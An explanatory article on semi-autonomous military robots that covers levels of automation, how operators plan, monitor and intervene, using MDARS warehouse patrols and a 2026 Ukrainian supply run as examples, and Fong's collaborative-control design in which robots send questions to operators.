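# Semi-autonomous military robots: human supervision and robots that ask for help

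## Remote control, semi-autonomy and full autonomy

A semi-autonomous military robot is an uncrewed vehicle or aircraft that does part of its work alone while a person does, or approves, the rest. It may drive itself to a point a soldier has marked on a map, or fly a search pattern and leave the soldier to judge what the camera shows. Semi-autonomy lies between teleoperation and full autonomy. In teleoperation, a person steers the machine continuously from a distance, usually by watching its video and moving a hand controller. A fully autonomous machine completes its task after launch with no human input.

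Armies were already using teleoperation in the Second World War, when they steered small tracked vehicles from a distance. In *Supporting Complex Robot Behaviors with Simple Interaction Tools* (2007), Bruemmer, Gertman and colleagues observed that most robots in the field were still teleoperated, even though laboratories had plenty of semi-autonomous ones.

Armed forces want semi-autonomy because they have too few operators to steer every machine by hand, radio links are slow and unreliable, and machine perception still fails where a person's would not. According to Bruemmer and colleagues, US Army engineers reported that a teleoperated mine-clearing system needed at least three operators. The National Research Council's *Interfaces for Ground and Air Military Robots* (2005), the record of an army-supported workshop, mentions that laser rangefinders had difficulty detecting holes in the ground.

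### One journey, five arrangements

A supply robot might have to carry water and ammunition from a depot to a platoon two kilometres away along a farm track. Halfway there, something blocks its path. Its laser rangefinder registers a surface at bumper height, but its sonar registers nothing. The obstacle could be tall grass, which the robot can flatten, or a wire fence. *Robot as Partner*, by Fong, Thorpe and Baur, uses a similar case, in which a robot's range sensors disagree about whether anything is in its way, to compare what different control arrangements allow.

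In plain teleoperation, the robot supplies a camera and motors, and the operator does all the perceiving and deciding. The operator sees something on the track on a screen, decides that it is grass and pushes the stick forward. The link therefore has to carry live video one way and a stream of steering commands the other, with little delay and no long gaps. The operator's view is also narrow; Bruemmer and colleagues repeat a comparison with driving while looking through a soda straw. In everyday speech, "remote control" means the same thing as teleoperation. NIST's *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework* (2008), a glossary that the US standards agency compiled with the armed services and industry, reserves the term for control by an operator who watches the vehicle directly, without a video feed.

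With automatic collision protection, the operator still looks, chooses and steers, but software can use the robot's own range sensors to override the operator's commands. In Bruemmer and colleagues' version, the software works out the highest speed from which the robot could still stop about two inches short of an obstacle ahead, and keeps the robot from exceeding it, whatever speed the operator commands. A robot like this stops at the grass because its laser detects a surface and the software cannot tell that the surface would bend. The operator has to switch the protection off to go on. The link carries the same video and commands as before, but a late command is less likely to cause a crash.

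In waypoint driving, the operator marks a series of points on a map instead of steering, and the robot drives through them in order, passing each within a set tolerance. The operator does most of the perceiving in advance, while studying the map or an aerial photograph to choose the route. The robot senses its own position and steers towards the next point. The link carries only a few coordinates out and position reports back, so a slow radio is enough. However, the robot may meet things that the map or photograph didn't show, such as grass. A robot that only follows waypoints will drive into them, while one that also has collision protection will stop and wait until somebody looks through its camera.

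Under supervised autonomy, the operator gives the robot a destination and some limits, such as staying off the main road or arriving before dark. The robot drives itself, planning its route and revising it as its sensors report, while the operator watches and can change the plan. Fong and colleagues list three things a conventional robot can do when its sensors disagree. It can wait for the path to clear, which may never happen, look for a way round, which takes time and fuel, or drive on and risk damage. A person watching could settle the matter from one photograph, so in collaborative control, a variant of supervised autonomy, the robot sends the operator a photograph and asks for help. The operator sends goals over the link, and the robot sends back a map, status reports and the occasional image. The robot can keep working through a gap in the signal.

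A fully autonomous robot perceives, decides and acts with no operator to look at the photograph. It needs no link after launch, and its choice between waiting, detouring and driving through depends on what engineers built into its software before departure. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* gives the example of the V2U, a loitering munition (a drone that stays in the air until it finds something to attack) that Russia deployed in February 2025. It can reportedly select and attack a target without an operator, and it works where jamming prevents radio control, though someone still has to send it. Fong and colleagues call "fully autonomous" something of a misnomer, because such control is rarely fully automatic and a person still supplies the high-level goal.

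NIST's definition helps set the lower boundary of semi-autonomy by requiring that the machine be able to work by itself between human inputs. Waypoint driving and supervised autonomy meet this requirement, but teleoperation with collision protection does not quite meet it, because the robot stops moving when the operator lets go of the stick.

Bruemmer and colleagues built a similar series of control modes into the Robot Intelligence Kernel, control software from the Idaho National Laboratory that ran on more than a dozen kinds of robot. They divided the work into four responsibilities: setting the task's goals, choosing the direction, producing the motion and preventing collisions. In teleoperation the operator has all four, and each further mode gives one more to the robot, starting with preventing collisions and ending with setting goals. In the mode between collision protection and supervised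 autonomy, the robot drives and the operator gives hints about direction. Without hints, the robot typically takes the widest path. They rarely used the fully autonomous mode.

### Autonomy function by function

Driving, searching and firing are separate tasks, and a designer can automate one and leave another entirely to a person. A single level of autonomy therefore describes a whole robot poorly.

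The best-known scale of automation never applied to whole vehicles in the first place. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied underwater machines with mechanical arms. Some of the movements needed correcting faster than a picture could reach the operator and a command could get back, so a computer had to handle those movements on the spot. Other steps could wait for a person. The two researchers therefore graded each single decision by how much of it the computer took over. FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US aviation agency's design standard, reproduces a later wording of their ten levels. Applied to the decision about how to get round the grass, they run as follows:

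1. The robot offers no help, and the operator works out a route.
2. The robot displays every route open to it.
3. It narrows the routes down to a few.
4. It suggests one route.
5. It takes the suggested route if the operator approves.
6. It takes the route unless the operator vetoes it within a limited time.
7. It takes the route and then tells the operator.
8. It takes the route and tells the operator only if asked.
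9. It takes the route and tells the operator only if its software rates the matter worth reporting.
10. It takes the route without involving the operator at all.

Military writers call level 5 "human in the loop", meaning that the system cannot act until a person approves, and level 6 "human on the loop", meaning that the system acts unless a person stops it. The two may look alike when communications work, but if the radio fails while the operator is still deciding, a level 5 robot stays where it is and a level 6 robot proceeds.

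The US military also defines autonomy in weapons mainly by the operator's role, not by how sophisticated the machine is (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The same hardware can therefore change category when the operator switches its mode. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) cites Brian Cox's description of a system that can perform its functions with a human in, on or out of the loop, as the operator prefers.

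The 1978 scale mainly grades how a person and a computer share a decision, but the work also includes steps before and after the decision. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) split it into four stages, each with its own level of automation: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. For the supply robot, these are scanning the track, classifying the shape as grass or fence, choosing to drive on, and turning the wheels. A semi-autonomous robot might scan and steer without help while a person does most of the classifying and choosing, and a single level for the whole machine would not show that division.

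A mine-clearing robot that Bruemmer and colleagues developed to a US Army requirement illustrates the unevenness. It had to find buried mines and mark a safe lane one metre wide. First, a small uncrewed aircraft photographed the area. The operator then aligned the aerial picture with the ground robot's own map by clicking on landmarks visible in both, such as fence posts and the corners of buildings. This took four clicks and gave a more reliable match than software achieved alone. The operator also specified the lane. The robot then planned its path, drove, swept its detector from side to side and sprayed dye on the ground, green for the cleared lane and red for the mines. It displayed the planned path on the operator's screen as a row of coloured cones, which the operator could drag to change the path.

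The operator chose the ground, and the robot proposed a path that could be corrected and did the spraying. The operator had no live video or joystick, and the link needed so little capacity that the group thought a mobile-phone modem would have been enough. One could fairly call the robot hardly autonomous in picking the lane but almost completely autonomous in driving down it.

Automating one function can affect how well a person performs the others. *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human-machine system performance* (2014) describes an experiment in which twelve professional pilots flew a simulator. They always did the tracking and monitoring manually, while the computer did none, part or all of the targeting. In the partial condition, the computer located and identified the target, and the pilot controlled the weapon's release. Tracking errors were higher when the pilots did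 everything by hand than in either automated condition. Automation can also add work. Parasuraman and colleagues warn that it changes what the human does and can require new coordination.

Newman (2020) objects to scales of this kind in *Coming to Terms*, an aviation magazine article, arguing that "autonomous" is a yes-or-no word because an actor performs a task either with supervision or without it. This is a fair complaint about giving a whole aircraft a single score, but a yes-or-no label loses too much detail within a single function, because levels 5 and 6 both count as supervised and yet behave differently when the link drops. Jamieson and Skraaning raise a more damaging objection, doubting that levels of automation predict much about how people and machines will perform together or give designers useful guidance. The levels are safest as a vocabulary for describing who does what. NIST's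 framework partly addresses the problem by rating a machine's independence from its operator alongside the difficulty of the mission and of the surroundings. A robot that crosses a forest alone is no more independent than one that crosses an empty car park alone, but it is more capable.

For decisions with greater uncertainty and risk, the FAA standard advises designers to go no higher than level 4 on the scale, where the machine suggests and the person chooses. This advice is for civil aviation, and a robot under fire or out of radio contact may not have a person available to choose.

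### Supervisors and minders

As the robot takes over more functions, the operator's job changes from driving to supervising. A supervisor sets goals and limits, watches progress, and changes the plan or takes control when needed. As part of that role, the operator is also a minder, who watches the robot and steps in when it is stuck or wrong. On the run to B, the same soldier is a supervisor when choosing the destination and a minder when the robot halts in front of the grass. An intervention is any operator action that changes what the robot was doing on its own, from one click to approve driving on to ten minutes at the hand controller.

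NIST divides the work between a supervisor, who follows one or more robots at the mission level, and an operator, whom the supervisor can assign to a robot in trouble. The operator diagnoses the problem, solves it if possible and hands the robot back. One person may do both jobs. According to the National Research Council's workshop record, operators are likewise expected to switch between monitoring, controlling and supervising, which place different demands on their eyes, hands and attention.

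## How an operator supervises a ground or air robot

*Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984), the record of a US workshop, divides the supervisor's job into five functions: planning, instructing the computer, monitoring its work, intervening when necessary and learning from the result. The functions feed back into each other at different speeds. While monitoring, the operator makes small adjustments at very short intervals. Intervening leads to new instructions after a longer delay, and learning changes the plan more slowly still, perhaps only for the next trip.

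The operator supervises the robot through at least two computers. One, at the control station, turns commands into tasks and sensor data into a display. The other, usually aboard the robot, reads the sensors and runs the motors. Sheridan and Hennessy point out that an operator who sees everything through a computer may not know whether the machine is reacting to its surroundings or only carrying out steps computed in advance.

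Two ground systems illustrate the five functions. In October 2026 the Lava regiment, a robot and drone unit of Ukraine's National Guard, reported a supply run in the Kharkiv sector on which software did most of the driving. In the 1990s the Mobile Detection Assessment Response System (MDARS), a joint programme of the US Army and Navy, sent robots to patrol military warehouses and called a guard only when something unusual happened.

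### Planning

In planning, the operator decides what the machine will do by itself and when it should stop. The Lava regiment needed an extra robot for planning. According to *93% of route without operator*, a report by the Ukrainian news site Censor.NET, a survey vehicle first travelled the route and scanned it with lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses. Software built a 3-D model of the terrain from the scan, and the supply vehicle then navigated by it. The model gives the planner a far more detailed picture than a map would, but a vehicle has to travel the route and bring back a scan before the supplies can move.

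Errors arise when the ground changes after the survey, because the model will not include a new shell crater or burnt-out car. MDARS robots had the same weakness even in orderly warehouses. They corrected their position by measuring the distance to walls, crates and reflective markers, which technicians had written into the program for each route. In *Early User Appraisal of the MDARS Interior Robot*, Laird, Everett and colleagues describe a 1998 trial at Anniston Army Depot, Alabama, where warehouse workers had moved some crates six inches to a foot back from the aisle. The robot's software treated the extra distance as a steering error and angled the robot towards the crates. This put the robot out of position, so it registered the next crates in the row, which had not moved, as obstacles. The staff had to push the moved crates back into line. On another occasion, a forklift backed into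 a column that carried a marker and shifted it about five inches, which caused another navigation error.

A supply track under fire changes more than a warehouse aisle does, so a vehicle could not navigate far with a model alone. As Lava's supply vehicle drove, its cameras detected the road, the road's edges and any obstacles, and the software used this information to choose the vehicle's movements.

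### Instructing

Next the operator enters the plan in a form the computer can carry out. On the Lava system, the operator can correct the track and set speeds for particular sections, according to the corps statement in Interfax-Ukraine's *"Лава" вперше в історії провела успішну місію НРК під керуванням штучного інтелекту*. Ideally the station then shows the operator the resulting plan before the robot moves, as the row of coloured cones did for the mine-clearing robot.

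Operators can enter a complicated plan quickly. Overland AI (2025), a US company that makes self-driving military vehicles, had soldiers run 15 missions with two of its vehicles at Fort Leonard Wood, Missouri. Some soldiers planned two simultaneous missions, with more than 20 checkpoints and five tasks per vehicle, in under three minutes. Others gave the vehicles new tasks mid-mission when the enemy did something unexpected. These figures come from the manufacturer, which reported how fast soldiers entered plans but not how many mistakes the plans contained.

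Mistakes at this stage are awkward because a robot will carry out a wrong instruction just as it would a right one. Some come from the display. The MDARS map originally showed only a plan of the warehouse, and the guards told the engineers that they did not know exactly where the building was, so the engineers added the surrounding buildings and a north arrow. The guards also had only about two hours of training, and Laird and colleagues concede that the guards should have had considerably more.

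### Monitoring

Monitoring means watching a system that usually works and adjusting its settings while it runs. Lava's operator follows the vehicle's movement and can change its route or speed without taking the controls. The corps argues that this spares people an exhausting job, because steering a ground robot takes hours of concentration and one mistake can end the mission. The Ukrainian news agency UNIAN notes that operators who don't have to steer can pay more attention to mines and attack drones.

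Andrii Kopach, who commands the regiment's ground-robot battalion, said the operator "stops being a driver and becomes a dispatcher" who watches the vehicle and intervenes only where necessary. He eventually wants one dispatcher to supervise several vehicles.

MDARS had gone further in this direction by the mid-1990s. *Controlling Multiple Security Robots in a Warehouse Environment*, by Everett, Gilbreath and colleagues, describes a system meant to run itself until a condition required a person. The control computer regularly polled each robot for its position, heading and battery voltage, and showed the guard a map. It treated an intruder alarm, a lost robot, a failed self-test or a low battery as an "event", ranked events by urgency, and centred the map on the robot with the most urgent one. If the event needed a person, the computer also assigned that robot to a second screen, the Operator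 Station, from which the guard could aim the robot's camera, choose a new destination or steer it with a joystick.

The software handled some events without the guard's help, such as sending a robot with a low battery to its charger. Software on the robot also screened out nuisance alarms and alerted the guard to an intruder only after confirming the detection. The guard did not have to stay at the console. When US Marines tested a later MDARS in 2014, the project manager said the robot would notify the operator, who could then return to the control station and decide what to do, ExecutiveGov reported.

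A guard using such a system depends on its alarms. At Anniston, the intruder sensor worked well for several months, then began reporting intruders with high certainty in an empty warehouse. Engineers found that dust from worn electrical contacts was causing short circuits. A false alarm at least brings someone to the screen, but the system alerts no one to a problem that its software does not class as an event.

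Sheridan and Hennessy expected operators who distrust a system to spend much of their time checking its low-level functions, and beyond some point to prefer doing the job themselves. This depends on how trustworthy operators believe the system is, and that belief may be wrong. Checking the camera every few seconds saves little effort compared with driving the robot. But an operator who never checks is relying on the software to detect its own failures.

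### Intervening

Sheridan and Hennessy use "intervene" to mean interrupting the automatic control, either to stop one task and start another or to take over manually. The operator first has to work out what has gone wrong. A later version of Sheridan's list, published by the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES), makes diagnosis a separate function between monitoring and intervening.

On the Lava run, the operator took over for 1.4 of the 20 kilometres. The software drove the other 18.6, or 93% of the route. Some reports left out the operator. UNIAN, citing the Ukrainian outlet United24 Media, wrote that the vehicle had covered nearly 20 kilometres "without human intervention". The confusion probably comes from a short post in which the regiment described almost 20 kilometres without an operator, quoted in RBC-Ukraine's *Українські військові вперше провели бойову операцію з НРК на автопілоті*.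 The post is compatible with the 18.6 kilometres in the longer statement, but anyone who took "almost 20 kilometres" to be the whole route would conclude that the operator never took over. The longer statement deserves more weight because it is more precise and less flattering to the unit that issued it. RBC-Ukraine also reported that an operator supervised the whole mission and could step in.

The regiment has not explained why the operator took over. The stretch may have been too difficult for the software, or the crew may have planned to drive it by hand. It is also unclear whether the vehicle stopped for help or the operator noticed trouble first. Without these details, it is hard to judge how useful the 93% figure is, because a robot that fails on even a few metres of a route may not deliver its supplies. The figure also comes from a single mission on a surveyed route, and from a regiment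 that helped the developer, Apex AI, define the software's requirements.

Most interventions on MDARS were routine. Jolts from cracks in the concrete floor sometimes set off the robot's bumper switches and triggered an emergency stop, and the guard had to press Resume. If a wheel dropped into a crack that ran along the aisle, the guard could sometimes use the console to steer the robot out. Otherwise, somebody had to go to the warehouse and lift or push it.

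An operator can cause a fault by intervening. Guards sometimes pressed Halt while a robot was on its charger, and the engineers never learned why. The command ended the program that monitored charging, so the software kept listing the battery as low even after it was full, and the robot stayed where it was. Pressing Resume would have restarted the program, but a guard could hardly have guessed that from a screen showing a parked robot.

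### Learning

After the mission, the operator uses what happened to plan the next one. The most useful record to keep from a run like Lava's would be where the operator took over, because the crew could set a lower speed there next time or choose another route. Sheridan and Hennessy suggested that the computer should store its operating history so that operators could ask what had happened and when. Operators could also use the same data to simulate what would happen if they tried something different.

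Engineers applied many of the lessons from Anniston. They made the bumper switches less sensitive, filled the worst of the cracks and put an insulating coating on the sensor contacts that had caused the false alarms. The guards could have found these faults but not fixed them, so a military unit that buys a robot also needs a way to report problems to the manufacturer.

People can also conclude too much from a successful run, since one delivery is little evidence of how often the vehicle will stop. The Lava regiment expects to use the system for evacuation next, and a stop on open ground is far more serious with a wounded passenger aboard than with a load of water.

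### Ukraine's ground robots in 2026

Lava's mission was part of a very large supply operation in which people still do most of the driving. Ukrainian forces completed 31,398 ground-robot missions in October 2026, more than four times the 7,511 in January, according to Defence Ministry figures in Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month for robot warfare* (2026). Channel 24's *Українські військові встановили рекорд із застосування НРК* (2026) lists the ministry's monthly figures, which add up to 171,253 missions from January to October. These totals leave out robots that never arrived, because units log only successful missions, which earn them points to spend on equipment.

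President Zelenskyy has announced the production of 50,000 ground robots in 2026, and the defence minister wants robots to do all front-line logistics (Defense News, *Ukraine ramps up ground robot production to spare soldiers, haul ammo*, May 2026). Typical loads are 200 to 300 kilograms (*UGVs have completed more than 66,300 missions since beginning of year*, 2026). War on the Rocks found that about 95% of the 3rd Assault Brigade's ground-robot tasks are logistics or evacuation and 2% are combat. In Lava's regiment, robots handle up to 90% of deliveries.

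The ministry's totals do not separate missions that a person steered from those a person supervised, but accounts from the front mostly describe steering. War on the Rocks puts the usual supply and evacuation routes at 15 to 20 kilometres and typical speeds at no more than 15 kilometres an hour, so one mission may take hours of uninterrupted control. Near Pokrovsk in March 2026, a robot needed 12 hours to fetch a casualty from about 12 kilometres away. Operators in a ground-robot unit in the Kharkiv region sat at video screens with controllers in their hands when Reuters visited for *Behind the killer robots of Ukraine's new warfare 'revolution'*, published in September.

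Even Ukraine's best-known robot assaults relied on remote control. Soldiers steered the ground robots by hand in the December 2024 attack near Lyptsi, according to the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a US research institute, cited in The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* (2026). Steering the robots remotely keeps soldiers out of danger but frees few of them for other work. "So far, we haven't reduced personnel, we've reduced risk," a battalion officer, Oleksandr Yabchanka, said in Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's new ground drones are hitting the battlefield in ever-increasing numbers* (July 2025).

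Lava presented its run as the first of its kind in combat, but the Ukrainian manufacturer Tencore also claims a world first, for a 17-hour front-line route on which AI drove its robots, according to Katola (2026), in *AI drives Ukrainian ground robots on 17-hour front-line route*. Tencore also says it ran a combat mission in the summer, before Lava's announcement, though it called that one only "maybe" the world's first and did not name the unit involved. Two organisations were still announcing such missions as novelties in the last months of 2026, when Ukrainian robots were making about a thousand trips a day, so supervised driving must have been a very small part of the total.

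### Supervising an aircraft

Aircraft reached this stage much earlier, partly because there are few obstacles in the air. An autopilot can fly a long route using its position, height and speed, without having to interpret camera images.

Pilots still fly some uncrewed aircraft by hand. Andrii Hrytseniuk, the head of the Ukrainian government's defence-technology cluster Brave1, recalled in NV's *«Пятый уровень автономности»* in October 2025 that in the early years of Ukraine's drone war, one pilot flew one first-person-view (FPV) drone entirely by hand. The video often breaks up in the last part of an attack, when a hill or trees block the signal or jamming sets in. Developers therefore added software that completes the flight to a target after the pilot loses effective control. The pilot still teleoperates the drone for most of the flight and hands over only the end of it.

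Among larger aircraft, the US Air Force's MQ-1 Predator required more manual flying than its RQ-4 Global Hawk. The Predator had an autopilot for cruising, but its pilot sat at a ground station with a stick, throttle and pedals, and landed the aircraft using video from a nose camera. The Global Hawk's pilot uses a keyboard and mouse instead of a stick. The aircraft taxis, takes off, follows its route and lands by itself, while the pilot changes the mission by sending commands such as a new altitude or heading.

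For an aircraft like the Global Hawk, the mission plan is a list of waypoints, each with a position, altitude and speed, together with instructions for what to do if the radio link fails. The operator loads the plan, then monitors a map showing the aircraft and its planned route, alongside fuel, engine and airspeed readings. To intervene, the operator usually edits the plan, for example by moving a waypoint or ordering the aircraft to circle while deciding what to do.

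Errors in such a plan can go unnoticed until the aircraft reaches the step that contains them. In December 1999, a Global Hawk that had landed safely at Edwards Air Force Base in California ran off the taxiway and damaged its nose. Its computer had followed the mission plan, which called for a taxi speed of 155 knots, a speed that a pilot controlling the throttle would never have chosen.

Stick-flown aircraft had many of their accidents during take-off and landing, and automating these phases means the operator no longer has to fly them by hand. Automation requires precise measurements of the aircraft's height and position relative to the runway, which come either from satellite navigation with corrections from a ground station or from a radar beside the runway that tracks the aircraft and sends it guidance. The operator still decides whether to land, chooses the runway, confirms that it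 is clear and starts the sequence, and can order the aircraft to break off and go round again.

Designers of aircraft controls also speak of "management by exception". Sometimes they mean what MDARS did, which was to have software monitor the readings and alert the operator when one left its normal range. More strictly, the term means level 6 on Sheridan's scale, while "management by consent" means level 5. If the software works out a new route around a storm while the operator is busy with another screen, the aircraft keeps to the old route under management by consent, but takes the new one under management by exception because the operator has in effect agreed by not objecting.

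The software may also coordinate aircraft, which an operator would otherwise have to do. The Ukrainian company Swarmer makes a program that determines which drone in a group will strike first and adapts if, for example, one battery runs down. According to an officer quoted by NV, one unit had used it more than a hundred times, and that officer usually flew three drones with it. At one stage, users also had problems because the drones were transmitting too much data. In 1984, Sheridan and Hennessy had advised designers to give a supervisor all the information a decision requires and no more.

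## Collaborative control: the robot asks the human questions

The MDARS software helped the guard notice when a robot was in trouble, but the guard still had to use a camera view and a map to work out what the robot needed. Between 1999 and 2003, Terrence Fong, Charles Thorpe and Charles Baur, of Carnegie Mellon University and the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne, developed collaborative control, a design in which the robot sent the operator a specific question, often with a picture, and its software used the answer.

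*Advanced Interfaces for Vehicle Teleoperation* (Fong, Thorpe and Baur, 2001) lists reconnaissance and surveillance as applications. The US military was developing robots to scout, keep watch and find targets, and it wanted a small number of operators to handle them. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) funded part of the work through two of its robotics programmes. The researchers were also interested in planetary exploration, and they tested the design on small wheeled research robots, not military vehicles.

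### The operator as a fallible component

Conventional designs rely on the operator to recognise that a task is beyond the robot. Fong and colleagues pointed out that if the operator misses this, a robot under supervisory control can only stop or go on performing badly. They wanted the robot to be able to get help without waiting for somebody to notice.

Having the robot ask the human questions reverses part of the usual relationship, in which a person uses the robot as a tool. *Collaborative Control* (Fong, Thorpe and Baur, 1999) described the human as an "imprecise, limited source of information, planning and capability", comparable to the system's other noisy modules, whose output is sometimes wrong. Software that uses a sonar has to allow for false echoes and missing readings, and software that uses a person has to allow for wrong answers, late answers and no answer at all. The robot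 could also modify the operator's advice if it was unsuitable, although it still followed the operator's overall strategy. It is harder to say who is in command when the robot asks for permission to use force.

In an ordinary supervisory system, the operator gives the robot commands. Under collaborative control, the operator could also tell the robot what a picture showed or make a judgement for it. An early list of messages included "How dangerous is this?", which the operator answered with a number, and "Where do you think I am?", answered with a position on a map.

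The robots needed this kind of help because every sensor they carried failed in some ordinary situation. Fong and colleagues compared the sensors by placing a vehicle in front of a smooth, blank wall with a large plant close by. The sonar detected the plant but put the wall at the wrong distance, because sound glances off a smooth surface. The stereo cameras, which judge distance by matching details between two images, found the wall's edges and part of the plant but missed the blank middle of the wall. The laser scanner measured the wall well but missed the plant, because it scanned only a single flat plane. Together, the three sensors detected everything in the scene. But a robot cannot tell from distances alone whether the plant would bend if the robot drove over it, which a person can often judge from a photograph.

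### Four requirements

*Collaboration, Dialogue, and Human-Robot Interaction*, by Fong, Thorpe and Baur, sets four requirements for a robot of this kind. One is self-awareness, meaning that the robot must detect the limits of its own abilities and the operator's, and use them to decide whether to ask for help or solve the problem alone. At the patch of grass, the supply robot's software would have to detect that its laser and sonar disagree and that a person with a photograph could probably resolve the disagreement. This is difficult because a robot that mistakes a fence for grass with full confidence will not ask. Later researchers devised more exact rules for deciding when to ask.

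The robot also had to be self-reliant. Since the operator might be away or mistaken, the robot had to avoid hazards, monitor its own condition and put itself in a safe state without help. In the group's system, a "safeguarded" controller handled this and could stop the robot when it detected a risk of collision, a tilt that might roll the robot over, a high temperature or a weak battery.

The dialogue requirement was that the robot and operator each be able to convey information, ask questions and judge the answers. They communicated through about thirty fixed messages, not ordinary English, and nearly all the messages concerned moving the vehicle. The operator could send commands and a few questions, such as how the current command was progressing, and the robot could send status reports and its own questions.

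Finally, the robot had to adapt to operators with different skills, for instance by asking each one only questions they could answer. The system did this by assigning each operator to a type with scores that stayed fixed during use, so an operator who gave several wrong answers in a row kept the same accuracy rating.

### How a question reached the operator

The operator used PdaDriver, a program on a palm-sized computer, to steer the robot directly or tap waypoints on a map or a still camera image. Separate software modules handled jobs such as finding the robot's position, building the map and avoiding collisions. Several modules could generate questions at once, so they all sent them to a program called the QueryManager, which chose which ones to show the operator.

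The robot sent each question as a message containing the wording, any accompanying picture or map, the accuracy and expertise a person needed to answer it, whether the answer should be yes or no or a number, how urgent the question was and when it would expire. The QueryManager stored incoming messages in a temporary list sorted by priority, and an indicator blinked on the operator's screen. When the operator tapped the indicator to show that they were free, the QueryManager filtered the list for questions suited to that operator and delivered the most urgent one. It discarded expired questions without showing them.

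Suppose the supply robot stops at the grass and asks whether it can drive through. The question expires after one minute. Soon the robot's battery monitor sends a more urgent question, which stays valid for five minutes. The operator is busy with another vehicle and taps the indicator after two minutes. By then the robot has backed away from the grass and started round the edge of the field. The operator sees only the battery question, because the QueryManager has dropped the one about the grass. If it had kept that question, the operator might have looked at the old photograph and given the robot permission to drive through whatever was now in front of it.

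According to Fong and colleagues, if the operator didn't answer, the software could raise the robot's level of autonomy so that it tried to solve the problem itself. In his doctoral thesis, *Collaborative Control* (2001), Fong counted it as an advantage that the system could use human help without requiring a prompt answer. The advantage depends on the problem. A robot that is unsure about grass in its path can look for another route, but one whose motors have stalled may have to wait.

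Some questions came with a map, and Fong, Grange and colleagues (2001), in *Multi-robot remote driving with collaborative control*, described how the software built it. The map was a grid of 200 by 200 cells, each representing a square 10 centimetres wide, so it covered an area of 20 by 20 metres. Every cell held a number from −127, meaning clear, through 0, meaning unknown, to 127, meaning an obstacle. As the robot moved, small errors in its estimate of its own position accumulated, and older parts of the map became less reliable. The software therefore moved every cell's value towards zero by an amount

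Δcv = K<sub>t</sub>Δt + K<sub>r</sub>Δr

where Δt is how far the robot had travelled since the last update, Δr is how far it had turned, and the two constants represent how quickly each kind of movement adds to the error. Turning on the spot adds more than driving straight, because these robots turned by skidding their wheels. On the screen, recently mapped areas looked crisp and older ones looked faded, which gave the operator an idea of how far to trust them.

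### Which questions reached which operator

Fong and colleagues defined three types of user and gave each one three scores.

| Score | Novice | Scientist | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 30 | 50 | 100 |
| Expertise | 30 | 100 | 100 |
| Query interval | 60 | 30 | 0 |

Accuracy estimates how often the person answers correctly, and expertise estimates how well they know the task or subject. The query interval reflects how often the person can take a question, and is higher for someone who needs more time. The novice and the scientist have no training or experience in remote driving, but the scientist can answer questions about a special subject, such as rocks. The expert understands the system and answers quickly. The researchers assumed these scores rather than measuring anyone's answers.

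Each question had its own thresholds for accuracy and expertise. The robot would accept almost anyone's answer to a question with a low accuracy threshold, while a high threshold meant that a wrong answer could endanger the robot. For three of the questions, the accuracy threshold could vary from 0 to 100 depending on the situation. The table below lists the ten questions in shortened form and shows who would receive each, assuming that a user qualifies by meeting or exceeding both thresholds.

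| Question from the robot | Answer | Accuracy needed | Expertise needed | Novice | Scientist | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can I drive through? (image) | Yes/no | 50 | 50 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Is this a rock? (image) | Yes/no | 0 | 50 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Very cluttered here. What top speed? (map) | Number | 0–100 | 50 | No | If threshold is 50 or less | Yes |
| Motors stalled. Can you come and help? | Yes/no | 0 | 0 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
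| Rollover danger. Can you come and help? | Yes/no | 0 | 0 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Motion control is off. Turn it on? | Yes/no | 50 | 0 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Safeguards are off. Turn them on? | Yes/no | 50 | 0 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Collision danger. Turn safeguards off? | Yes/no | 100 | 0 | No | No | Yes |
| High temperature. What safety level? | Number | 0–100 | 0 | If threshold is 30 or less | If threshold is 50 or less | Yes |
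| Low power. What safety level? | Number | 0–100 | 0 | If threshold is 30 or less | If threshold is 50 or less | Yes |

A score equal to the threshold must be enough, because otherwise even an expert, with a score of 100, would never receive the question about collision danger.

The expert receives all ten questions. The scientist always receives six and sometimes three more, but never the one about whether to turn the safeguards off when the robot is close to a collision. The novice always receives two, both requests for somebody to walk over and help, and may also receive the questions about temperature and power when the threshold is low.

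These results fit poorly with one of the group's main claims, that a single yes or no, even from a novice, is often enough to get a robot out of trouble. Under these thresholds, a novice never sees the picture of the obstacle and cannot approve driving through it. The thresholds fit better with an earlier paper, in which Fong and colleagues recommended collaborative control mainly for operators with some expertise. They also leave a gap in protection when the safeguards are off and the only operator is a novice, because the robot cannot ask to have them turned back on and its own software has to decide.

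### The cardboard cat and the two-robot tests

In the simplest demonstration, the researchers put a cardboard cat in a robot's path in an office. The robot detected an obstacle with its sonar, stopped, sent the operator a camera picture and asked whether it could drive through. The operator answered yes, and the robot drove on. A real cat might have returned much the same echo, so the decision depended on how the operator interpreted the picture. The test shows that the parts of the system worked together, but one correct answer is very little evidence of how often operators would judge such pictures correctly.

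In an exploration test, a program called RockFinder searched for objects of a certain colour and asked the operator whether each one was a rock. If the operator said yes, the robot stayed where it was. The program was crude, but this mattered less because the operator could reject its mistakes.

The researchers used the same approach for intruders. In an indoor surveillance test, one operator used two robots, first to explore an unfamiliar area and then to watch for people entering it. Whenever a robot stood still, its software compared successive camera images to detect movement. A robot near the door detected someone walking in and sent the operator a picture with a box around the moving area. It asked whether this was an intruder and said it would follow the person if the operator answered yes.

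The robot waited for approval, which puts the human in the loop. Fong, Thorpe and Baur (2003), in *Multi-Robot Remote Driving With Collaborative Control*, suggested that if the operator failed to answer within some period, the robot might sensibly start following the person until the operator told it to stop. That would put the human on the loop. The change would matter more for the robots with "intruder countermeasures" that they also mentioned, because an operator's silence would be a much weaker basis for using countermeasures than for following someone.

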